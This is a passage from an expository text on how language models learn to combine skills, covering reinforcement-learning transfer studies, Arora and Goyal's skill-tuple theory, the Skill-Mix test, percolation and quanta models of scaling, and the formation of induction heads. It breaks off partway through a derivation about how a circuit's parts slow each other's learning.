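In other experiments too, practice on separate skills transferred poorly to their combination. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning often scored above 69 per cent on separate mathematical skills but usually failed problems that needed two of them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models to insert and delete items in data structures such as lists and search trees. Practice on single operations helped slightly with long runs of insertions and hardly at all when insertions and deletions alternated. Practice on whole sequences improved performance on both the sequences and the single operations.

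Part of He and colleagues' explanation is that each operation in a sequence acts on the result of the previous one, and practice on single operations may not cover those intermediate states. On this view, some of the apparent failure to combine skills is a weakness in the component skills, which work on the inputs in the component test but not on those that arise within the task.

The evidence is less consistent on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills when its earlier training included no examples of combining them. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to evaluate expressions and solve for unknowns in an unfamiliar number system. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that chained three to five such parts. The model improved substantially if its earlier training had included a few two-part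 chains, but not at all if it had included only the separate skills.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues note the tension with Yuan's result. One possible reason is that Yuan's model already solved some pairs before the second stage, so there were successes to reward. A model that begins with chains of three or more may succeed too rarely to learn from its attempts. The models also differ in size and earlier training data, and either difference could matter.

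Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small transformer from scratch to remove uncertainty about its earlier training data. The model learned rules for replacing a group of letters with a single letter, and then had to reduce long strings to a given letter. On the harder problems, the output limit was too short for applying the rules one at a time, so the model had to merge several replacements into one. Before reinforcement learning, it solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts per problem, but afterwards it solved many of them within 16 attempts.

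Whether the model learned to merge steps depended on how it encountered the rules in training. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained two versions that saw replacements equally often, but one saw them in longer unbroken runs. That version developed merged steps earlier and more strongly, while the other lagged far behind despite practising the same components as often.

In their records, the model's successful solutions early in reinforcement learning consisted mostly of single replacements. Merged steps began to increase around iteration 5,000 and overtook single replacements around iteration 12,500. The connection arrived late, but the changeover took about 7,500 iterations, longer than the reinforcement learning that preceded it.

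## Using several skills at once: skill tuples, skill graphs and the Skill-Mix test

A model can practise pairs of skills directly, as Yuan's model did, but ordinary text often requires more than two at once. For example, to see who "they" are in "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," a reader has to resolve a pronoun, follow the word "because" and know something about councils and demonstrations. A skill tuple is a set of k skills that one task requires at the same time. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) uses this sentence about the councilmen to show that understanding even a short text takes a mix of skills. The theory tries to explain why models seem to handle far more tuples than they can have met in training.

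### From falling loss to combined skills

Arora and Goyal treat language as a graph with two kinds of node, texts and skills. Each text is between a paragraph and a few pages long, and is linked to every skill a reader needs to understand it. They assume that every text needs the same number of skills, drawn at random from one long list. They test whether a model understands a text with multiple-choice questions. Competence on a skill is the share of correct answers on texts linked to that skill, and competence on a tuple of skills is the share on texts linked to all of them. These definitions let them avoid specifying what it means to combine skills.

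The next step connects loss to wrong answers. Part of a language model's loss is unavoidable, because several next words are often reasonable. The rest, called excess loss, comes from the model's mistakes. Under the published scaling laws (formulas fitted to many training runs), excess loss roughly halves when parameters and training data both grow tenfold, which takes about a hundred times as much computation. Arora and Goyal assume that errors on the questions are proportional to excess loss, so the share of texts a model fails also roughly halves.

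Those failures could still pile up on a few skills. A model that fails 5 per cent of texts might fail every text that needs irony. The proof allows the failures to fall on any texts at all, and uses the random links to limit the pile-up. Let θ be the share of failed texts and n the number of skills per text, and pick any group that makes up a fraction α of the skills. On average, a fraction α of the failed texts' links would go to that group. No set of failed texts can send a larger fraction x there if

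nθ · D(x‖α) > H(θ).

Here H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ) grows with the number of ways to choose the failed texts, and D(x‖α) = x log(x/α) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − α)) measures how improbable such a lopsided set of links is. When the improbability outweighs the number of choices, no such set exists.

To extend this to pairs of skills, Arora and Goyal join the texts two by two and count a joined text as failed if either half fails. The failure rate at most doubles, and the same formula applies with pairs in place of single skills. For texts that need eight skills each, the table gives the failure-rate ceiling that holds for at least 80 per cent of the skills, pairs or sets of four.

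| Share of texts failed | Single skills | Pairs | Sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 98% | no limit |
| 10% (after a tenfold increase in scale) | 31% | 56% | 98% |
| 5% (after a further tenfold increase) | 16% | 31% | 56% |

After one tenfold increase, a model performs as well on pairs of skills as it did on single skills before, and after two it performs that well on sets of four. These figures are guaranteed minimums, so a real model may do better. The arithmetic follows the conjunctive rule at high reliability. If a skill's failure rate falls from ε to ε/2, two such skills together succeed with probability (1 − ε/2)², which is close to 1 − ε, the earlier success rate of a single skill.

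The table shows no sudden jumps, and Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence". Their theory explains why a model can become competent at a huge number of skill combinations soon after it learns the single skills, but not why that competence would appear suddenly.

The result depends most heavily on random mixing. If skills always came in the same groups of eight, all the failures could fall on a few groups, and a model that failed 5 per cent of texts could be useless at 5 per cent of skills. The link between question errors and excess loss is also essential, since without it a falling loss would not be evidence of understanding. The scaling law only determines how much larger the scale must be. If a fivefold increase halved the excess loss, the same increase would make the model as competent at pairs of skills as it had been at single skills. The errors need not be spread evenly over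 texts, but no single text may have much of the total weight. Arora and Goyal also allow for separate bodies of text, such as news and mathematics, but acknowledge that they can't predict how fast the loss falls within each.

### More combinations than a corpus can hold

A list of 1,000 skills contains 499,500 pairs, 166 million sets of three, 41 billion sets of four, 8.3 trillion sets of five and 1.4 quadrillion sets of six. Suppose the training data contain ten trillion tokens, divided into 100 billion short texts. If every text used a different set of skills, the corpus could include all the sets of four, but at most 1.2 per cent of the sets of five and 0.007 per cent of the sets of six. Real coverage would be lower, because common skills often occur together. A corpus ten times as large would include at most ten times as many sets, while going from five skills to six multiplies the number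 of possible sets by 166. A model that succeeds on even a tenth of the sets of six must therefore be handling combinations that were absent from its training data.

### The Skill-Mix test

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, built a test from this argument. They collected 101 language skills, nearly all simple enough for an average college student to understand from a definition, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each question, a program picks k skills and one topic at random. The model receives a definition and an example of each skill, and must illustrate all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences on the topic. One question combined duelling with self-serving bias, metaphor, statistical syllogism and everyday physics. GPT-4 wrote as a duellist who claimed to be as certain of victory as an object is to fall, to be nimble like most duellists of such renown,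 and to be able to lose only because the ground was uneven. The researchers themselves needed more than seven minutes on average to answer a question with four skills.

An answer earns one point for each skill it demonstrates, and one each for keeping to the topic, making sense and staying within the length limit. GPT-4 graded each answer three times, and the majority decided each point. Each model had three tries at every combination, and the best one counted. The table gives percentages for models from 2023.

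| Number of skills | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, full marks | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-4, share of skills shown | 96 | 88 | 88 | 86 | 84 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, full marks | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B, full marks | 28 | 2 | 0 | – | – |

The two GPT-4 rows score the same answers by the conjunctive and additive rules. Beyond three skills, the share of skills shown barely falls, while the rate of full marks keeps falling. Raising the share to the power of the number of skills gives a full-mark rate of 68 per cent for three skills, which matches the observed rate, and 35 per cent for six, where the observed rate is 29 per cent. This is only rough evidence for the product rule, because the share counts as zero whenever an answer is off topic, doesn't make sense or misses the length requirement. Answers also have fewer sentences than skills, so some skills have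 to share a sentence.

Scores depend a good deal on the grader. LLaMA-2-70B gave its own answers full marks on 90 per cent of pairs, while GPT-4 gave them full marks on 28 per cent. Yu and colleagues found in spot checks that GPT-4 was the more reliable grader. Five human graders' scores differed more from one another than their average differed from GPT-4's.

To test whether GPT-4 could combine skills in ways it had not seen in training, Yu and colleagues removed the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the answer mentioned by name. GPT-4 then earned full marks on 12 per cent of questions with five skills and 8 per cent with six. They estimated from the frequency of skills and topics in a public corpus that at most 7 per cent of five-skill combinations, topic included, would occur in training, and 0.1 per cent of six-skill ones. The estimate treats skills as independent,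 and nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on. A later estimate for a corpus of two trillion tokens raised the five-skill figure to 11 per cent, only just below GPT-4's 12 per cent. The six-skill result is much safer evidence of novelty, because GPT-4's 8 per cent is far above the original estimate of 0.1 per cent.

### Practice on three skills, tests on five

That later estimate comes from Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, who tried to teach the ability to smaller models. They trained LLaMA-2-13B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 14,000 texts in which GPT-4 had successfully used one, two or three skills. The texts that combined two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. The main test used other kinds, such as logic and reasoning about other people's beliefs, which had appeared in the training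 texts only one at a time.

Practice on single skills alone raised the rate at which LLaMA got full marks on single skills from 46 to 87 per cent, but its score on sets of three rose only from 4 to 5 per cent. If LLaMA could combine the skills without further learning, a rate of 87 per cent on each would give about 66 per cent on three. Having to fit three skills into two sentences explains part of the shortfall, but the same model reached 37 per cent after practice on combinations, so most of what it lacked was learnable. This looks like a late connection, though the pattern was less clear in Mistral, where practice on single skills alone raised the score on sets of three from 8 to 20 per cent and practice on combinations raised it to 49 per cent.

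The gains extended to larger sets than either model had practised. On the full list of skills, LLaMA's score rose from 1 to 15 per cent on sets of four and from 0 to 6 per cent on sets of five. Arora and Goyal's theory doesn't cover this, because it limits the size of a tuple to the number of skills in a training text. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general ability to combine skills. They did each training run only once, but regrading with Claude 3 Opus confirmed the trend.

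The difficulty of a combination depends on how the skills are arranged as well as how many there are. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented models' solutions to Countdown, the number game, as trees of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, the models solved larger problems and used tree shapes they had not been trained on, but they mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones.

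Later models lose much less accuracy when a task mixes skills. In *Toward Skill-Native LLMs*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) built tasks of two to ten steps in which each step needs a different kind of skill and uses the previous answer, such as a derivation followed by a schedule. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 72.8 per cent on questions that use only one skill to 68.2 per cent on the steps of these tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 81.7 to 76.3. The small open model Qwen3-4B dropped further, from 28.4 to 15.8. These scores are averages over steps, so the share of tasks with every step right would be lower. A common error was to keep using the previous step's skill. The test measures a chain of skills rather than several in one sentence, and its scores are not comparable with the original Skill-Mix scores.

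### When scattered links join up

Another family of theories does predict a threshold. They are modelled on percolation, a process studied in physics. If links are added at random between many points, the points form small clusters at first. Past a certain density of links, one giant cluster contains a sizeable fraction of all the points.

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues trained a small transformer on an invented language with a grammar and rules about which words go together. The language had 900 nouns and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes, so that, for example, a man could walk but a telephone could not. Its training tasks were writing sentences, unscrambling them and building them from given words.

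The training curve had three phases. The network learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At about 1,000 steps, just as its grammar first reached its best level, its accuracy at matching subjects, verbs and objects jumped from near zero to perfect. Unscrambling improved soon afterwards. The network learned to match nouns to descriptive properties much more slowly. Its accuracy stayed just above the chance level of 10 per cent until about 10,000 steps, then climbed to between 30 and 35 per cent. Remembering the pairs it had seen would have given at most 20 per cent accuracy, so the network was also inferring pairs it had not seen.

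Lubana and colleagues explain this last phase as percolation. Suppose the network has seen "man" with "walk" and with "stoic", but "lawyer" only with "walk". The path from "lawyer" to "walk" to "man" to "stoic" is then a basis for accepting "stoic" with "lawyer". A single link between two clusters, each with 20 nouns and 100 properties, connects 4,000 new pairs in this way. The giant cluster starts to form when the number of links reaches about the square root of the number of nouns times the number of properties. For a class of 90 nouns and 1,800 properties, that is about 400 of 162,000 possible links. Since 400 links can reach at most 400 of the 1,800 properties, most pairs are still unconnected at this threshold.

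The theory predicts that four times as many properties should double the wait. When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of descriptive properties, the onset of correct noun-property matching moved as predicted. The wait for unscrambling sentences with such properties grew faster than predicted, as the 1.5th power of the number of properties, so four times as many properties meant eight times the wait. When they doubled the number of nouns, the power rose to nearly 2. They have no explanation for this. The improvement in matching, which they do explain, was gradual and ended far from reliable success, so it is not a sudden onset in the sense used here.

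*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) models a network that learns concepts from texts and skills from concepts. An advanced skill also requires certain simpler ones. Two skills become linked once they have occurred together often enough. Nayak and Varshney assume that these links are transitive, so a network that can combine skill A with B, and B with C, can also combine A with C. The network succeeds at a task if paths of links connect all the skills the task requires.

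If any two of S skills are linked with probability p, the share γ of skills in the giant cluster satisfies γ = 1 − exp(−pSγ). The only solution is γ = 0 until p passes 1/S, where each skill has one link on average. A task that needs m skills then succeeds with probability at least γ^m.

| Average links per skill | Skills in the giant cluster | Minimum success with 5 skills |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
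| 1.5 | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 32% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% |
| 5 | 99% | 97% |

If 1,000 skills have an average of three links each, 1,500 of the 499,500 possible pairs are linked. Direct experience of those pairs, 0.3 per cent of the total, would be enough for most five-skill tasks.

A threshold alone doesn't make the climb fast. If links accumulate at a steady pace, the minimum success rate on five-skill tasks rises from 10 to 90 per cent as the average number of links per skill grows from 1.6 to 4. This rise takes longer than reaching 1.6 links did. The steps in Nayak and Varshney's curves are sharper because, in their model, most pairs of skills reach the required number of joint occurrences at about the same model size. The curve is smoother for tasks that draw on skills at many levels, and it has several rises with plateaus between them for tasks that draw on a few separate levels. Nayak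 and Varshney chose the numbers behind these curves for illustration and did not fit them to real models.

### Enough links, or every component

Under the conjunctive rule, a task fails if any component is missing. In a graph, two skills combine if every link is present on at least one path between them. Most possible links can be permanently missing, and deleting one at random from a well-connected graph usually changes little. Teaching the model almost any large batch of new pairings could push it past the threshold, whereas a conjunctive task requires the particular component that is missing. The two rules can also operate together, as in γ^m, where every skill must belong to the cluster but no particular link is required.

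All this depends on transitivity, and the evidence for it is mixed. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) supports it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that learned two forms of argument separately, each as a new word in its vocabulary. The model practised each form by itself or with up to two other Skill-Mix skills, but never with the other new form. It could then use both in one text with high accuracy, although the prompts also gave a definition and an example of each.

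*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports the opposite for operations on strings of digits, such as shifting them left or swapping neighbours. Each new skill was a block of learned numbers placed before the input, while the models' weights stayed fixed. The new skills combined almost perfectly with familiar operations from training. If this ability to combine were transitive, two new skills that combine with the same familiar operations would also combine with each other. In a single pass, they did so between 0.9 and 6.4 per cent of the time on average, depending on the model, compared with 88 to 100 per cent when the model wrote out the intermediate result and applied the second skill separately.

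Another test in the same study suggests why. The researchers trained skills next to particular partner blocks, and the combinations reached a median accuracy of 98.0 per cent in one model and 95.3 per cent in another. When they replaced each partner with a separately learned block for the same operation, which scored at least 90 per cent on its own, accuracy fell to 12.7 and 0.5 per cent. In these models, the link was between two particular learned blocks and did not carry over to another block that did the same job.

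## The quanta model: learning as the acquisition of separate units

Arora and Goyal took the smooth fall in a language model's loss as given and asked what it implies for combinations of skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, tried to explain the smooth fall itself. They propose that it is the sum of a great many abrupt steps, each of which occurs when the network gains one unit of skill or knowledge, such as a fact or a rule for continuing a number sequence. They call each unit, which a network either has or lacks, a quantum (plural quanta), after Max Planck's idea that energy comes in discrete amounts.

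The theory makes three assumptions. First, many prediction problems break down into a list of quanta, and a network's performance depends only on which of them it has learned. Second, some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so a well-trained network learns them in order of usefulness, and it learns more of them if it is larger or trained for longer. Third, how often the quanta are used follows a power law, in which the k-th quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1) for some positive α. If α is 0.5, the fourth quantum is useful one eighth as often as the first.

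### How abrupt steps add up to a smooth curve

In the simplest version, every prediction uses exactly one quantum. The loss on a prediction is b while the network lacks that quantum and a once it has it. If p_k is the share of predictions that use quantum k, a network with the first n quanta has an average loss of

L_n = a(p_1 + … + p_n) + b(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …).

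Each share p_k equals k^−(α+1)/ζ(α+1), where the constant ζ(α+1) = 1 + 1/2^(α+1) + 1/3^(α+1) + … makes the shares add up to 1. Replacing the sum over the missing quanta with an integral gives

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) · n^−α / (α ζ(α+1)).

The excess loss, L_n − a, therefore follows a power law too. The table shows the first ten quanta for α = 0.5, assuming that the first takes 1,000 training steps to learn and that rarer ones take proportionally longer. The last two columns give the excess loss as a percentage of its starting value.

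| Quantum | Learned at step | Predictions that use it | Excess loss left | Power-law formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 38.3% | 61.7% | 76.6% |
| 2 | 2,800 | 13.5% | 48.2% | 54.1% |
| 3 | 5,200 | 7.4% | 40.8% | 44.2% |
| 4 | 8,000 | 4.8% | 36.0% | 38.3% |
| 5 | 11,200 | 3.4% | 32.6% | 34.2% |
| 6 | 14,700 | 2.6% | 30.0% | 31.3% |
| 7 | 18,500 | 2.1% | 27.9% | 28.9% |
| 8 | 22,600 | 1.7% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
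| 9 | 27,000 | 1.4% | 24.8% | 25.5% |
| 10 | 31,600 | 1.2% | 23.6% | 24.2% |

Each row represents an abrupt drop, but the drops soon become too small to see on a graph of the total. By the tenth quantum, the formula for a smooth curve gives a value less than 3 per cent too high. In a real network, each drop also takes some time, which makes the curve smoother.

Michaud and colleagues assume that each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, so the number of quanta is proportional to the number of parameters and the excess loss falls with exponent α. For data, they assume that a network needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it. A training set of D examples contains about D·p_k that use quantum k, so the last quantum the network can learn, quantum n, satisfies D·p_n = τ. That makes n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls with exponent α/(α+1). The same exponent holds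 for training steps if learning time is inversely proportional to frequency. With α = 0.5, halving the excess loss takes four times as many parameters but eight times as many examples.

### A task made of known quanta

To check that a real network can behave this way, Michaud and colleagues built a task with known quanta. Each network received 100 random bits and a marker for one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask used its own three bits, and the network had to discover which three and output their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with α = 0.4. The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons.

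During training, the loss on a single subtask stayed flat and then dropped, though the network may have been making gradual progress before the drop. The drops came at different times, generally earlier for more frequent subtasks, and the average loss fell smoothly. A similar pattern appeared across network sizes, with each subtask having a rough minimum size below which networks failed at it.

The exponents agreed less well with the theory. For training steps, the theory predicts 0.29, but the measured value was 0.45. One reason is that a subtask half as common took only about 1.75 times as long to learn, instead of twice as long, but that alone would raise the predicted exponent only to 0.35. With more training data, the number of subtasks learned grew about as predicted, although the loss fell faster than predicted when α was small. The experiment shows that learning separate units can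 produce a smooth curve when the data contain separate units, but not whether ordinary text contains them.

### Looking for quanta in language models

Tests on the Pythia language models gave mixed support for the quanta model. Average loss followed a power law with exponent 0.083 across the six smaller sizes that Michaud and colleagues tested, but the largest model did not fit the trend. If every prediction depended on one quantum and had the same two possible losses, losses on single tokens would cluster around two values. The researchers found a peak near zero but no second peak.

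The researchers then tried to find the quanta by comparing gradients, which list how strongly the loss on a prediction depends on each of the network's weights. Predictions that rely on the same mechanism should have similar gradients. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, left out those it could predict by simple copying, and sorted the rest into 400 clusters by the similarity of their gradients. One cluster contained tokens that continued a numerical sequence. In a separate model trained on children's stories, one cluster contained the comma after opening phrases such as "Soon".

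It is hard to know what these clusters represent. In most of them, the predicted token is always the same, so they might reflect a shared output instead of a shared skill, although Michaud and colleagues usually saw a common reason for the prediction. They chose the number of clusters themselves. The method also puts each token in just one cluster, as if predicting it depended on one quantum, which they consider unrealistic. Liu and colleagues object that the quanta found this way often don't match skills that people can interpret.

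The cluster sizes are weak evidence for the theory because the method for estimating their exponent is too imprecise to distinguish the predicted value from many others. Ranked from largest to smallest, the sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. When they applied the method to the parity task, where the true exponent was −1.4, it gave −1.1, an error of 0.3.

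In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) looked for quanta in a narrower task. They trained a small transformer on 300 numerals to produce English number names, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346. They extracted 13 candidate quanta by measuring which predictions improved together between checkpoints. Three developed almost entirely before the first saved checkpoint, and the others developed in separate bands between about 250 and 1,500 steps. A simpler model built from the candidates chose the same next word as the transformer 84.7 per cent of the time. However, the method forced each candidate to be either on or off for a given prediction, so the result doesn't show that the transformer itself works in on-off units.

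The original transformer made its largest errors on numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3002, for which the candidate quanta were only weakly active. Minniti and colleagues wrote a program for naming numbers, turned its 20 subroutines into a network, and trained a larger transformer to match both that network's internal signals and the right answers. Accuracy on these numbers rose from 61.7 to 89.0 per cent. The extra training covered every subroutine, so the gain can't be attributed to one missing component.

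The shape of the overall curve provides another test. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with many passes over the same limited text. Standard scaling formulas add one term for model size and another for data, so they predict that extra text lowers the loss equally in small and large models. In these experiments it helped large models more. A formula inspired by the quanta model, in which size and data jointly limit what a network learns, fitted better than both the standard formula and the plain quanta one. A better fit to the average loss doesn't show that the units exist, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that an underlying smooth process might be the simpler explanation.

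### Predictions that use one quantum or several

Michaud and colleagues also plotted the loss on single tokens against model size. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. They call a prediction monogenic if it depends on one quantum, like a trait that depends on one gene, and polygenic if it depends on several. They had only one training run for each model size, and they warn that some of the sharp drops could be noise.

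In the quanta model, the quanta behind a polygenic prediction combine by the additive rule, so each reduces the loss by its own amount. If a prediction uses the ten quanta in the table equally, its loss falls by a tenth at step 1,000, by another tenth at step 2,800, and so on until step 31,600. Under the conjunctive rule, the same prediction would fail until step 31,600 and then succeed at once, even though the network learns the same quanta at the same steps. Extra quanta make the improvement more gradual under the additive rule but only delay it under the conjunctive rule. The basic quanta model therefore predicts a sudden onset only for abilities that depend on one quantum, or on several that the network happens to learn at about the same time.

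Whether learning looks gradual or sudden also depends on the scale used to measure it. A language model's loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so equal drops in loss multiply the probability by equal factors. If each of ten quanta doubles the probability, starting from 1 in 1,024, the loss falls in ten equal steps, but the probability is only 1 in 32 after five quanta and passes one half only with the tenth.

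Quanta are hard to detect when predictions are polygenic, because a single loss curve mixes the effects of several quanta. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tried to separate these effects. Training moves a network's weights in many directions at once. The researchers chose a small set of directions along which the loss had the greatest curvature, and estimated how much movement in each one contributed to the change in each example's loss. They then grouped examples whose loss changed at the same time along the same direction.

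They first tried this on a model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves recovered only the position of the digit in the answer. Grouping them by direction also recovered carrying, which some answer digits require as well as the sum of the two digits above them. In a model trained on English, the method found grammatical constructions that showed sudden changes along one direction while the ordinary loss fell smoothly. The arithmetic result is more convincing because anyone can check which sums need a carry. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most. Every curve has such a moment, so finding one isn't enough to establish that the change was abrupt.

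### Why one skill might arrive abruptly

The quanta model assumes that a network gains each unit suddenly, but doesn't explain why. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, offer an explanation based on the layers of a network. In their model, the strength R of a skill is the product of two adjustable numbers, one for each of two layers. While both are close to zero, changing either one has almost no effect. As one grows, the training signal to the other becomes stronger, so growth speeds up until the skill nears its full strength S. The result is an S-shaped curve:

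R(T)/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R(0) − 1) · e^(−2ηpST)).

Here T is training time, p is the frequency of the skill and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. If the skill starts at a millionth of its full strength, reaching 10 per cent takes 2.6 times as long as climbing from 10 to 90 per cent. Halving the frequency doubles both times. This multiplication happens during learning, so a single skill can emerge late and improve quickly even if the task has no separate components that must all succeed.

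Nam and colleagues tested the formula on a two-layer network with five parity subtasks. They set one constant using a network trained on a single subtask, and the formula then predicted when the ability to do each of the five would appear. Onset times in a small transformer also followed the predicted power law. The two-layer network took longer than predicted to reach full strength because several neurons contributed to each parity and learned at different speeds.

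### Skills that depend on other skills

The main objection to both this formula and the original quanta model is that they treat each skill as developing independently of the others. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that quanta might form a hierarchy in which some require others. But a list ordered only by frequency cannot represent a composite skill that becomes learnable once its components are learned, which is the case that matters most for completion.

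Skills can also arrive one after another without any such dependence. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a small network on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task began to improve quickly only when the network had finished learning the common one, and it took about twice as long to learn, not ten times as long. Liu and colleagues call this the domino effect and attribute it to competition between the tasks during training. Some training methods adjust each weight by a similar amount however small its gradient is. The common task has the larger gradients, so it determines the direction of nearly every adjustment until the network has learned it. After that, the rarer task determines the direction.

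If the skills are learned strictly in sequence, like falling dominoes, the k-th is learned at a time proportional to k, and the loss falls with exponent α in training steps instead of α/(α+1). On a task with 500 parities, the exponents under the most effective training settings tended to lie between these two predictions. Because of the domino effect, a composite skill that appears just after its components may have appeared then only because it was next in the sequence.

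To tell the two possibilities apart, Liu and colleagues trained a network on three equally common tasks: the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. The network began to learn the last task just after it had mastered the other two. When they replaced the four-bit task with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which was equally hard but shared no bits with the two-bit tasks, the network learned it much later. The network must therefore have used the two smaller parities to some extent when it learned the original four-bit one.

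Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found a much stronger effect with a harder composite task. Each of four component tasks was to compute the parity of its own four bits, and the composite was to compute the parity of all sixteen. The researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the five tasks, and 27 learned the composite. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite alone learned it within two billion examples. This may be because a network can compute the four small parities in its first hidden layer and combine those four results in the second. Networks with only one hidden layer learned more slowly, and 19 of 40 succeeded. Since they did better than networks trained on the composite alone, the mixture must help in some other way too.

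The training mixture included the composite task itself, whereas the language models that showed poor transfer had practiced the skills separately. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and say that real tasks may not show such strong effects. The skills also did not occupy separate parts of the network. When the researchers removed as many neurons as they could while preserving one composite skill, the network could often recover part of an unrelated composite skill after brief retraining, though this varied between runs.

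Minniti and colleagues combine frequency and dependence in a theory where the time needed to learn a missing quantum is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network already knows, divided by the share of examples that use it. They first trained a network on 64 separate parity tasks. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop on the median task, and the network generally learned the more common tasks first.

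They then built 32 composite tasks. Each combined its own parity with one that all the tasks shared, and the answer was 0 only if both parities were 1. The loss on one task fell to about half a bit when the network learned the task's own parity, then to nearly zero when it learned the shared one. The first drop was partial because the task's own parity determines the answer only when it is 0, in which case the answer is 1. When it is 1, the answer depends on the shared parity, and a network that hasn't learned that parity can only guess. If the answer had been the parity of the two parities, as in the sixteen-bit task, the loss would have stayed at one bit until the network had learned both.

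How often the composite tasks occurred also affected the order of learning. When they were 1.1 times as common as their components, the network learned the components first. When they were five times as common, it learned most of the composites first, apparently learning them directly.

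## How the components of an induction head come together in training

In the parity experiments, the researchers chose the components and built the composite task from them. Language models also learn a composite ability, continuing a repeated pattern, just by training on ordinary text. The circuit that does this is small enough that researchers can measure its components and even supply them to a network one at a time.

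### Two heads that continue a pattern

If a text reads A B C A B, C is a good guess for the next token because it followed B the first time, but a single standard attention head cannot find it. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a list of numbers computed at the current position (the query) with one computed at each earlier position (the key). The key at C contains information about C but not about the B before it.

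An induction circuit solves this problem with two heads in different layers. A previous-token head in the earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The position of C then stores both its own token, C, and the preceding token, B. An induction head in the later layer compares the second B with these stored predecessors, attends to C, and raises the probability that C comes next. Neither head can do this alone, so the circuit follows the conjunctive rule.

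The procedure doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so researchers test for it with a random sequence of tokens repeated once. A model can predict the second copy only from the first. A head's induction score measures how strongly it attends from each token in the second copy to the token that followed the same token in the first copy.

### A bump in the loss

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) first reported that the loss changes suddenly when these heads form. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. During this window, the loss briefly fell more steeply, which made a small bump in its curve. The models also became much better at in-context learning, which is using the earlier part of a text to predict the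 later part. Olsson and colleagues measured this by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token than on the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 before the window and about 0.4 after it, and it hardly changed for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

After the change, a model reading the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel was better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

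The shared timing is weaker evidence for large models, because Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints of each. Some other change could also have caused both effects. For example, a model may learn at this point to pass information from one layer's heads to the next, which would help with much more than induction. To test the link, the researchers altered the architecture so that each head could blend the previous token's key into the current one, so the network did not have to learn the first component. One-layer models, which otherwise never form induction heads, then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier.

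Olsson and colleagues also removed induction heads from small trained models. In the attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, removing a head shows only that the model needs it at that checkpoint, whereas altering how heads form can show that their formation produced the ability. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their largest models, so the evidence for those models is mainly correlational.

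### Why unfinished parts hold each other back

In the model by Nam and colleagues, two layers slow each other's learning of a single skill. The parts of a circuit can do the same. Suppose the circuit's strength is the product of two numbers, a and b, and training reduces the loss

L = ½(1 − ab)².

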